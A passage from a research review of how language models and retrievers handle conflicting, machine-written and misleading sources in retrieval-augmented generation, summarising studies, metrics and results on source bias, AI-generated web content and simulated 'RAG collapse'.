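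Swapping a name in a passage cannot reproduce the surrounding text of an outdated page, which is consistent with itself and often contains signs of its age. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash and 11 specialised classifiers identify the type of conflict in CONFLICTS. Removing the publication dates did not significantly change any model's accuracy. They infer that the models recognised old pages from their content, such as the words "former" and "as of".

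Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with both kinds of conflict. The table shows how often three models gave exactly the expected answer to the natural questions.

| Model | Results without a conflict | Results with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1% | 42.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0% | 42.5% |

The two columns cover different questions, and questions that produce conflicting results may be harder for other reasons. The manufactured set uses the same 3,610 questions throughout. On that set, Phi-3's score fell from 30.3 percent with no swaps to 28.6 percent when a quarter of the passages contained one, and to 25.9 percent when half did. Those losses must come from the edits, but natural conflicts may have a different effect.

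The researchers also trained Phi-3 to identify "perturbed" passages before answering, a method from earlier work on manufactured conflicts. They used natural conflicts as training examples and labelled pages that gave wrong answers as perturbed. On the natural questions, this model scored 46.3 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for a version trained on the same questions without the labels. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the mismatch between natural conflicts and edited passages. But the training also lowered the score on the swapped passages, from 29.7 to 28.2 percent when half were swapped, so the method may just have worked badly for this model.

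Models may also find it harder to recognise agreement among real pages than among manufactured ones. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash judge whether a set of documents both supported and contradicted a claim. It detected 88 to 94 percent of the conflicts in three manufactured sets and 94 percent in a set of real web pages on contested questions. When there was no conflict, it was right 94 to 100 percent of the time on the manufactured sets but 84 percent on the real pages. This gap is only suggestive, because the 84 percent figure comes from 79 claims and more than half of the errors the researchers examined across all their datasets were mistakes in the labels.

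Natural misinformation was too rare in CONFLICTS for Khatri and colleagues to test, so they took 96 queries without a conflict and rewrote one result for each to state a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1 percent of the altered cases as misinformation, and 3.1 percent of the unaltered ones. It detected some kind of conflict in 71.9 percent of the altered cases and 25.0 percent of the unaltered ones. A current model can therefore miss a single false page among several accurate ones, at least when the false page is a rewritten version of a real one.

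### Answers that hide the disagreement

Manufactured conflicts are easy to score because they have one right answer. Half of the queries in CONFLICTS have no single right answer, so Cattan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response handled the conflict appropriately. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 83.3 percent of queries with complementary answers appropriately, but only 36.2 percent of those with differing opinions, where it often presented one side or strongly favoured one while presenting both. When the prompt named the type of conflict, the figure for differing opinions rose to 87.9 percent, which shows that the model could write a balanced answer but often did not identify when one was needed.

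These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Khatri and colleagues repeated the test on most of the same queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash, without its reasoning mode. Their judge approved 87.9 percent of all of Gemini's answers, whereas Cattan and colleagues had reported 65.7 percent. Naming the correct type still raised the share, to 95.3 percent.

More recent models also tend to state contested claims too confidently. *ConflictScore* tested GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 contested questions with real web pages. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and counted those that at least one page supported and another contradicted. Claims that acknowledged both sides did not count, because a page that supported part of a claim was treated as supporting it. Between 50 and 56 percent of the claims were counted as contested, and asking the models for balance changed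 the rate by at most about two percentage points.

### Relevance and signs of credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examines what makes a model follow one real web page over another when the two disagree. It uses yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, the researchers searched Google for statements on both sides, extracted the most relevant passage from each page, and kept it only if two models agreed on which answer it supported. The Llama 2 tests used 2,208 passages for 238 questions. This dataset, ConflictingQA, later supplied some of the queries in CONFLICTS.

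In each comparison, the model under test received one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", with an instruction to use only those texts. A passage's win-rate is the share of its comparisons in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair was shown in both orders. For instance, a "yes" passage paired with six "no" passages would appear in twelve comparisons, and if the model answered "yes" in nine of them, the passage's win-rate would be 75 percent.

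Wan and colleagues first looked for features associated with a high win-rate. Readability and range of vocabulary had no clear relationship with it. Embedding similarity between the passage and the question had a strong relationship with win-rate for Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM and Claude Instant, all from 2023, but not for GPT-4.

They then had Claude Instant edit the passages for "yes" and measured how the win-rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, did no better than the control and sometimes did worse. The win-rate rose substantially when edits tied the passage to the question, for example by putting "The following text is about the question" and the question itself at the top. Hagström and colleagues likewise found that references to outside sources made little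 difference to how closely models followed the evidence in DRUID.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore the signs of credibility that people use. The first claim has good support for the models they tested, since a sentence that adds no evidence should not make a passage more convincing. The second claim is less certain because the models received neither the web address nor the publication date, so they could not use a site's reputation unless the passage mentioned it. One of the "relevance" edits also added a sentence that made the passage's answer explicit, and a model may follow such a passage because its position is easier to identify.

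Some of the pairs did not really conflict. On whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one passage warned about erythritol and the other recommended xylitol. Both could be right, so comparing their credibility would not settle the question.

### Source labels on invented facts

To test whether a source's identity matters, researchers have to keep the text constant while changing who it comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places, organisations and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and each was attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

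The models had to choose between answer A and answer B. The researchers recorded the probability of A without sources and then with them:

Source preference = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 0.55 without sources and 0.70 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.55 removes any preference for A itself, and presenting each pair in both orders guards against a preference for whichever table comes first.

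All 13 models favoured a fact with a source over one without. Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual source. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

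Repetition could reverse these preferences. When two social media accounts gave the same fact in separate tables, every model favoured it over the government's version, with an average shift of 33.9 points. The shift was almost as large, 30.0 points, when both tables came from the same account, although the second copy added no evidence. But when the two accounts were both named above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government's version. The shift came mainly from the repeated text rather than the number of sources. Instructing the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition usually failed to restore the original ranking.

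This result is easier to interpret because the facts were invented, so no model could have learned the answer or anything about a particular newspaper in training. The tables also removed differences in writing style. With real pages, a model might prefer a government site because of its style, its agreement with what the model learned in training, or the model's knowledge of that agency. Adding web addresses to their passages could not have allowed Wan and colleagues to separate these explanations.

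But the design also removes much of what makes one source better than another on a particular subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, contrary to the usual ranking of newspapers above individuals. The two invented facts were also equally plausible, whereas on the web a well-supported claim often competes with an implausible one. Several websites may also reprint one press release with small changes or reach the same conclusion independently, so a system that ignored all repetition would lose the evidence of independent agreement.

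The experiment is also limited by its multiple-choice format, which did not let the models reason step by step or report that the sources disagreed. When a version added a "Can't be answered" option, most models still usually chose one of the two facts. The experiment is good evidence that source labels and repetition can each influence these models, but it is not enough to predict which of two real pages a current search assistant will follow.

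### Do models favour machine-written passages?

Two studies from 2024 appear to disagree about whether models favour passages that a language model wrote. In both, GPT-3.5 answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset for which a human-written passage had the right answer and a passage written by GPT-3.5 had a wrong one. It answered correctly 15 percent of the time in one study and 70 percent in the other.

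The lower figure comes from Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. They were studying systems that combine retrieved passages with background text that a model writes for itself. They built their dataset from Natural Questions and TriviaQA in three steps:

1. A retriever found the top Wikipedia passage for each question, and a language model wrote a background passage of about the same length from the question alone.
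2. The model under test answered the question twice, once from each passage. The researchers kept the question only if each answer appeared in its passage.
3. They kept the cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

About a fifth of the original questions remained. The model then answered these again with both passages in its prompt, in random order. GPT-4 answered correctly 91 percent of the time on Natural Questions and 95 percent on TriviaQA when only the generated passage was right, but 18 and 19 percent of the time when only the retrieved passage was right. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also did much worse when only the retrieved passage was right.

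Tan and colleagues summarised the preference in one number. If *g* is the share of answers that match the generated passage's answer and *r* is the share that match the retrieved passage's, then:

DiffGR = (*g* − *r*) / (*g* + *r*)

A value of 1 means the model always followed the generated passage, and −1 means it always followed the retrieved one. When only the retrieved passage is right, the ideal value is −1.

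GPT-3.5 favours generated passages even when they disagree with the answer it gives from memory. Tan and colleagues tested this because a model's own passage is likely to agree with its memory, which could explain the preference. They asked each question without any passage and kept only the cases in which the answer from memory differed from both passages' answers. For GPT-3.5, this left 457 of 857 cases on Natural Questions. The model followed the generated passage in 67.8 percent of them, the retrieved passage in 12.9 percent and its memory in 0.9 percent. This gives a DiffGR of 0.68, compared with 0.66 before the filtering, so agreement with the answer from memory cannot explain the preference. GPT-3.5 also favoured passages written by Llama 2 13B, with a DiffGR of 0.63. Memory could still play a part, because a generated passage can differ from the model's short answer and yet fit other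 things the model learned in training.

Similarity to the question explains some of the preference. In the TriviaQA cases where the generated passage was wrong, it still shared more words with the question than the retrieved passage did (average Jaccard similarity of 0.37 versus 0.18). The models tended to favour the generated passage more strongly as this gap widened. This is only a correlation. The researchers tried to have models write passages that answered the question without resembling it, but found this too difficult.

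The researchers were able to test the effect of completeness in an experiment. The retrieved passages were fragments of Wikipedia articles, cut to a fixed length, while the generated ones were complete short texts. The researchers therefore also had the models write longer texts, which were cut to the same length, either at the end of a sentence or wherever the limit fell. They kept the complete version and the two cut versions close in length and in similarity to the question. The table gives DiffGR for each version against the retrieved passage, in cases where the retrieved passage was right.

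| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete short text | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Longer text, cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Longer text, cut at the limit | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Broken sentences made almost no difference, but cutting a text short reduced the preference considerably in three of the four columns, though the models still favoured the generated passage. Completeness may not be the only thing that changed, because a complete short text may also state its answer more directly than the opening of a long one.

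### A matched comparison of human and machine wording

The higher figure, 70 percent, comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase 1,000 human-written passages from Natural Questions and 1,000 from MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, so the human and machine versions carried the same information. The wording changed, since GPT-2 predicted the paraphrases more easily than the originals.

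When both versions contained the correct answer, the researchers asked the model to answer the question and name the passage it had used. They report roughly neutral preferences, though GPT-3.5 had a slight preference for its own version, naming it over the human one in 55 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and analysis. Llama 2 named its own in 41 to 54 percent. Position had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, which named the first passage in 64 to 69 percent of cases.

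To create the conflicting pairs, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one. GPT-3.5 followed a correct human passage over its own false one 70.3 percent of the time on Natural Questions, and Llama 2 did so 81.4 percent of the time. The models followed the correct passage at almost the same rates, 70.9 and 81.0 percent, when it was their own and the human passage was false.

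Three differences in design could explain why the two studies obtained such different results for GPT-3.5.

| | Tan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wrote from | The question alone | A human-written passage |
| Where the wrong answer came from | The model's own mistake | A deliberate replacement |
| Which questions they used | Those on which exactly one passage gave a correct answer | A random sample |

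Replacing the original answer with a false one makes Chen and colleagues' test easier. GPT-3.5 could answer 44 percent of their Natural Questions items correctly every time from memory, which would help it reject a false passage. The rest of the passage may also have fitted the original answer better than the false one, as in the swapped passages that models resisted in Xie and colleagues' study. This mismatch could explain why GPT-3.5 followed the correct passage 58.6 percent of the time even on questions it never answered correctly from memory. Tan and colleagues' generated passages, by contrast, were written around mistakes that the model had made unprompted.

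A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues tests the first difference more directly. They had the models write new passages from the question and its correct answer instead of paraphrasing, then compared these with the other correct passages for 100 items. GPT-3.5 chose the new passage 86 percent of the time on Natural Questions and 75 percent on MS MARCO. Since no passage was wrong, neither replacement nor the choice of questions can explain this preference. Writing a passage for the question made GPT-3.5 favour it, but having a model paraphrase a human passage had little effect. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that tying a page to the question made it more persuasive.

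Llama 2 70B doesn't fit this explanation. It chose the new passages only 38 and 57 percent of the time, although the smaller Llama 2 models in Tan and colleagues' study strongly favoured generated text. The difference may be due to model size or to the method of measurement, since the passage a model names is not necessarily the one it used.

Tan and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about systems that add a model's own background text to the prompt, because that text can override a correct retrieved passage. They do not show that models favour text because a machine wrote it. Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that machine wording alone had little effect on two models from 2023, but a page that a model wrote to answer a common question could still have an advantage. Both teams placed the passages in the prompt themselves, so neither measured any preference that a retriever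 might add.

### A dataset with original and altered conflicts

A dataset with both natural and manufactured conflicts could show whether models handle them differently. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 conflicts that look suitable at first. They describe 1,734 (30 percent) as semi-synthetic, meaning that GPT-5 helped to add conflicting evidence or dates, and took the other 4,047 unchanged from existing datasets.

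But the "unchanged" original part also includes synthetic text. In some of its medical cases, the conflicting evidence consists of machine-generated chains of reasoning. It probably also includes items from ConflictBank, a dataset that Yang and colleagues describe as built by replacing entities.

The main results are also grouped by type of conflict rather than by whether the items are original or altered, and the two are closely linked. Most of the altered items belong to three types with a single correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy was 68.0 percent on conflicts over time, 61.5 percent on misinformation and 43.6 percent on conflicts that require several steps of inference. The other three types, which cover ambiguous names, differing perspectives and different levels of detail, consist of original items. Their score measures how evenly a summary draws on the evidence, so it cannot be compared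 with accuracy. The main results therefore cannot show whether models handle altered conflicts differently from original ones.

The first document had more than its share of influence even in the unaltered items, where GPT-5's additions cannot have been the cause. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different people or places with the same name, the first document accounted for 69 percent of the measured influence on its summary. These unaltered items had about three documents each, so an even split would have given it about a third. The first document also had more than an even share in the other two summary types, at 35 and 38 percent with around five documents each. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in all seven models they tested.

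Cuconasu and colleagues found that reordering retrieved passages hardly changed accuracy on questions with a known answer. But when documents support different answers, their order can influence which one the model follows or emphasises. A test of conflicting documents should therefore vary their order, whether they are natural or synthetic.

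## Machine-written text in search results

Tan et al. and Chen et al. added machine-written passages to the prompt. Search results now contain such passages too, because search engines index pages that publishers wrote with language models. A researcher who searches for human-written documents today will therefore also collect some synthetic ones, unless the search excludes pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

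### The share of machine-written pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that the share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. They used two detectors and corrected for the errors of each. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure, about one in ten .com pages, using the same archive and one of the same detectors. Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged without correcting for errors, which may explain only part of the gap. The share is higher among newly published articles, at about half since early 2025, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles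 as Humans*.

Search engines tend to favour well-linked sites, so these figures do not measure the share of machine-written pages that a retriever returns. Visokay and colleagues found machine text on 11.6 percent of pages from the most-linked domains and 27.5 percent of pages from the least-linked.

Several teams have measured machine-written text in search results directly. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing and looked for sites whose text is mostly machine-written. Law (2026), writing for Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, examined Google results in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*. The marketing agency Graphite also examined Google results in *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*. Two other studies checked the pages that AI systems cite: *Synthetic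 Sources?*, by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), and *RAG Collapse*, by Druck and Smith (2026) of Graphite.

| Source | Pages examined | Machine-written share | Detector and its measured errors | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Google's top ten, June 2026 | 8.4% in first place, 11.7% in tenth | Ahrefs' own; no error rate given | Sells the detector and search-marketing tools |
| Graphite | Articles in Google's first two pages of results, June 2025 | 14% | Surfer; flags 4.2% of human articles, misses 0.6% of machine ones | Sells marketing advice |
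| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing's top 20, 2025 | 13.6% of sites | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site; flags 0.12% of human sites, misses about 2% of machine ones | University research with some company funding |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | 16% | Pangram; flagged none of 200 human texts, missed 31% of 105 web articles | University research |
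| Druck and Smith | Pages cited by ChatGPT, June 2026 | 42.7% | GPTZero; in another Graphite test, flagged 1.4% of human articles and missed 0.1% of machine ones | Sells marketing advice |

The studies differ in their definitions as well as their detectors. Law counted a page only if at least 80 percent of its text appeared to be machine-written, while Graphite set the threshold at half. With Graphite's threshold, the share of machine-written pages in Law's data rises to 16.5 percent of first-place results and 21.2 percent of tenth-place results. Whatever the exact share, users often encounter such pages. For 43.8 percent of He and Govindan's queries, at least one of Bing's top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site.

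The estimates for ChatGPT are the hardest to reconcile. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 7.3 percent of its citations were machine-written, while Druck and Smith found 42.7 percent. Allaham and Diakopoulos's figures for other systems were 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini and 9.4 percent for Perplexity. They divided by all the pages each system cited, including those they could not read, which lowers all four of their figures. But the gap between the ChatGPT estimates is probably mainly due to the questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about politics, health and the environment, and the systems often cited Wikipedia and government sites. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for the best products, businesses or places, and marketers write pages to answer such questions. On these questions, 45.8 percent of ChatGPT's sources were machine-written, compared with 27.5 percent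 on their other questions, so a developer needs the rate for the questions that a system's own users ask.

### Detectors also face synthetic tests

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts they generated with recent models, and both detectors flagged every one. They also tested 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written text, and each detector did not flag about 30 percent. Some of those articles may have had human authors, so the true miss rate could be lower. If Pangram's miss rate is 31 percent, and the same holds for cited pages, the machine-written share of citations would be about 23 percent instead of 16.

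Detectors can also go out of date quickly. In April 2025, He and Govindan made 45 websites with Wix, a commercial site builder, and their method missed about 2 percent of them. Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, and the method then missed all 67 new sites. It also missed every site whose text came from GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram correctly classified all the posts they sampled from the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, versus about $300 for Binoculars. They ran their Bing searches in 2025, before the newest of these models came out, so this weakness should affect the Bing figure less than it would affect a repeat of the study today.

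He and Govindan's method for detecting machine-written text wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible. The method uses Binoculars, which looks for text that language models can easily predict, and the Bible had appeared many times in the models' training data.

### How a retriever learns to prefer machine text

A retriever has source bias if it ranks machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, or the reverse. Researchers measure this with Cocktail, a benchmark that adds a language model's rewrite of each human passage to existing search datasets. The two versions should carry the same information, which makes the comparison matched.

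Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 dense retrievers on 14 Cocktail datasets. They gave the result at rank *i* a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*), so that higher places count for more, and calculated each source's share of the total weight in the top five:

ΔNDSR@5 = human share − machine share

If machine versions fill the first three places and human versions the next two, the score is about −0.45. A score of −0.10 means that machine versions hold 55 percent of the weight and human versions 45 percent.

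Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a given query. All 70 of their scores were negative, ranging from −0.010 to −0.340. The other eight showed no consistent preference. One of them, Contriever, scored +0.280 on MS MARCO but −0.273 on HotpotQA.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight retrievers on the relevance labels of MS MARCO. On that dataset, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012, E5's from +0.094 to −0.044 and SimCSE's from +0.384 to −0.053. The shift towards machine text, which they describe as consistent, occurred in 34 of 42 comparisons. In the other eight comparisons, the retriever already favoured machine text, and training weakened that preference. Relevance training thus seems to move retrievers towards a mild preference for machine text, whatever their initial preference.

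The proposed explanation is that the relevant passages in the training data share some surface features with machine text. One is low perplexity, which means that a language model finds the passage easy to predict. Another is high inverse document frequency (IDF), a measure of how rare a passage's words are. For a word *t* that appears in df(*t*) of a collection's *N* passages:

IDF(*t*) = log(*N* / (1 + df(*t*)))

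In a collection of a million passages, IDF calculated with natural logarithms falls from 9.2 for a word found in 99 passages to 2.3 for a word found in 99,999. Huang and colleagues used the median IDF of the words in each passage. In MS MARCO, passages marked relevant had lower perplexity and slightly higher IDF than the rest of the collection. The machine versions in Cocktail also had lower perplexity and higher IDF than the human ones.

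During training, a retriever learns to score relevant passages above others. Any feature that helps separate the two groups can raise a passage's score, even if it has nothing to do with the query. If relevant passages tend to be more fluent, the retriever may learn to give fluent text higher scores, which favors machine-written text.

Perplexity and IDF alone can explain only a little of the retrievers' preference for machine-written text. Over about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the retriever's score had a correlation of between −0.021 and −0.033 with perplexity, and of at most 0.012 with IDF. A correlation of −0.033 accounts for about 0.1 percent of the variation in scores. Huang and colleagues also subtracted each human passage's embedding from that of its machine version, and found that the differences pointed in similar directions across datasets. The average difference partly aligned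 with the average difference between relevant and irrelevant passages. The retrievers may therefore respond to features of machine text that neither perplexity nor IDF captures. Length is unlikely to be one of them, since the preference remained when the researchers lengthened the machine versions.

### Correcting the preference

Huang and colleagues tried to remove the bias in two ways. In training, they changed the passages that the retriever learned to rank below the relevant one. The average score was −0.023 when these were passages marked relevant to other queries, so that they and the relevant passage had similar surface features. It was −0.109 when they were unmarked passages that looked similar to the relevant one. But the less biased retriever ranked relevant passages less accurately.

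The other correction needs no retraining. If *n* is the average direction from human to machine text, scaled to length 1, and *v* is a passage's embedding, the corrected embedding leaves out the part of *v* that lies along *n*:

*v*′ = *v* − ⟨*v*, *n*⟩*n*

The researchers estimated *n* from other datasets than the one they tested. The table gives average scores over five datasets.

| Retriever | Before correction | After correction |
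|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.093 | −0.009 |
| coCondenser | −0.142 | −0.074 |
| DRAGON | −0.105 | −0.070 |
| RetroMAE | −0.123 | −0.059 |
| TAS-B | −0.150 | −0.098 |

The correction nearly eliminated the bias in ANCE but left about two-thirds of it in DRAGON and TAS-B. When a newer model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the machine versions, the correction reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases. Removing *n* could discard useful information because it overlaps with the direction that marks relevance. Developers should therefore compare retrieval accuracy before and after the correction.

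Commercial search engines do not show the bias that Cocktail suggests. Graphite found that only 7 percent of Google's first-place articles were machine-written, half the overall share. He and Govindan found that machine-written sites had a median rank of 12 on Bing, against 11 for other sites. These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' findings. Cocktail pairs passages with the same content, whereas machine-written pages on the web may be less useful than competing pages or come from sites with fewer links. A company that searches its own files with a dense retriever has no links to rank by, so the bias could matter more there.

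### Flooding a search with generated pages

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated how search results change as machine-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and collected ten Google results for each. They then added one generated page per query in each of 20 rounds, until generated pages made up two-thirds of the pool.

The simulation used two kinds of synthetic page, well-written and adversarial. GPT-5-nano produced each well-written page by combining some of the original results into one article and including distinctive keywords from them. It wrote each adversarial page without seeing the originals, then replaced facts with plausible false ones. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged 67 percent of the well-written pages correct, compared with 52 percent of the original Google results and 38 percent of the adversarial pages.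 In each round, either BM25 or a language model chose the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano based its answer on them.

| Pages added | Ranker | Generated share of top ten, at 33% of pool | At 50% | At 67% | Answer accuracy before | Answer accuracy at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written | BM25 | 42.9% | 68.1% | 81.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Well-written | Language model | 45.1% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
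| Adversarial | BM25 | 14.0% | 24.3% | 19.0% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Adversarial | Language model | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

Well-written generated pages took about 80 percent of the top ten places, and accuracy hardly changed. Yu and colleagues call this a severe collapse in source diversity that accuracy scores conceal. They inferred the collapse from the share of generated pages and did not measure diversity separately. Much of that share follows from the study's design. A random choice from the final pool would have filled 67 percent of the top ten with generated pages, so the ranker's preference added only about 13 or 14 points. The concern about diversity is still reasonable, because the added articles only recombined the original ten results and contributed no independent evidence. Stable accuracy is unsurprising when the added pages are more often correct than the ones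 they displace.

BM25's exposure to adversarial pages was 24 percent when they made up half of the pool and 19 percent in the final round. Both figures are far below the pages' share of the pool, so BM25 ranked most of them low. One likely reason is that these pages lacked the keywords that the researchers had put into the well-written ones. BM25 might do worse against false pages that contain those keywords. The answering model almost never cited the adversarial pages (at most 0.5 percent of its citations), which helps to explain why accuracy with BM25 fell by less than three points.

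### Systems that retrieve their own answers

Yu and colleagues' simulation generated pages from the original search results. Druck and Smith studied a more direct loop, in which a model answers a question, someone publishes the answer as an article, and the model later retrieves that article. They call these articles "self-authored" and the resulting loss of variety "RAG collapse".

The simulations began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In each round, the model answered the question ten times and expanded one or more of the answers into articles. These articles replaced all the original pages at once in one simulation and one page per round in another. In the most realistic version, the articles joined the original pages in a pool, and a search chose the ten most relevant chunks.

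In its ten initial answers about who the best Twitch streamers were, GPT-5.2 named Kai Cenat every time, xQc five times and Squeezie twice. After five rounds of replacing one page at a time, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was now in all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, was in none.

For questions like this, Druck and Smith counted a collapse when all ten answers named exactly the same things. For questions that asked for advice, such as how to improve personal branding, they had GPT-5.2 compare ten pairs of answers and counted a collapse if it judged every pair to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 percent) ended in collapse.

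| Simulation | Model | Naming questions collapsed, start | End | Advice questions collapsed, start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all pages | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace one per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Replace one per round | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% | 80.0% | 6.7% | 68.9% |
| Replace one per round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% | 91.7% | 11.1% | 97.8% |
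| Search a growing pool | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |
| Search a growing pool, other questions | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 73.9% | 7.8% | 83.3% |

The variety among repeated answers to the same question collapsed. The researchers did not measure whether the answers became less accurate, and someone who asks once would not notice the change. But the answer that remained was partly arbitrary. When the researchers ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained each time.

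In the one-per-round simulation, 22.8 percent of the naming questions had already collapsed after a single self-authored article entered the prompt. At that stage, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9 percent of the self-authored articles, 9.4 percent of the other machine-written pages and 7.4 percent of the human-written ones. Self-authored articles answered the question more directly, but self-authorship still added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate after the researchers controlled for eight ratings of quality, while machine authorship by itself added nothing.

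Druck and Smith suggest that models are biased towards their own work, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of style and content. Content could explain much of the apparent bias. An article written by the model restates an answer it has just drawn from nearly the same pages, so the article is likely to agree with the model's next answer. Giving one model's articles to another would help separate the two effects, but the researchers leave that for later work.

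### What the simulations leave out

Both simulations rank pages by their text alone, so a new article on an unknown site is at no disadvantage. Web search engines also consider which sites link to a page. Considering links would probably slow both kinds of collapse but not prevent them, since even the most-linked domains carry some machine-written text.

The simulations also have no spam filter. Google does not treat all AI-made content as spam, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), but mostly machine-written pages seem less likely to enter its index. Law found 40 percent of these pages in the index, compared with 49 percent of pages with little machine text. Law attributes the gap to quality, but another possible reason is that newer or less established sites may use more machine text. A near-duplicate filter could matter more for RAG collapse than a spam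 filter, because the self-authored articles become so similar.

In these simulations, every new page comes from the model, while on the web people keep adding pages with new facts and other opinions. People also edit machine drafts, which can correct errors or add something the model did not know. Editing does not always restore variety, though. Druck and Smith point out that a writer might take a list of films from ChatGPT and write the article by hand. A detector would classify that page as human-written, but the page would still feed the model's own answer back to it.

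It is unknown whether RAG collapse is already happening. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on their visibility in AI search, as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) mentions, but Druck and Smith do not claim to have observed a collapse outside their simulations. They found that the machine-written share of ChatGPT's sources rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent between January and June 2026, but could not tell how many of the machine-written pages repeated ChatGPT's own answers, as the pages that mattered in their experiments did.

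## Misleading documents, found and fabricated

Adversarial pages did little damage in Yu and colleagues' simulated web, where the rankers put most of them low in the results. A misleading document can do far more damage if it reaches the prompt. The amount depends on whether researchers found or fabricated the document and on how they decided it was misleading.

### Reddit posts as evidence for political claims

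*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a benchmark whose misleading documents are posts that people wrote on Reddit. It has 2,648 PolitiFact-checked claims that US presidential candidates made between 2000 and 2024. The researchers dropped claims with middling ratings and sorted the rest into true and false groups of almost equal size. They had GPT-4 write a few keywords for each claim, then used them in a Google search restricted to Reddit, which returned up to ten posts.

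This produced 16,331 documents. GPT-4 judged each claim from one document at a time. The researchers labelled a document supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched PolitiFact's (16.4 percent of the total) and misleading if the verdict was the opposite (11.1 percent). The remaining 72.5 percent were on the right topic but did not help settle the claim.

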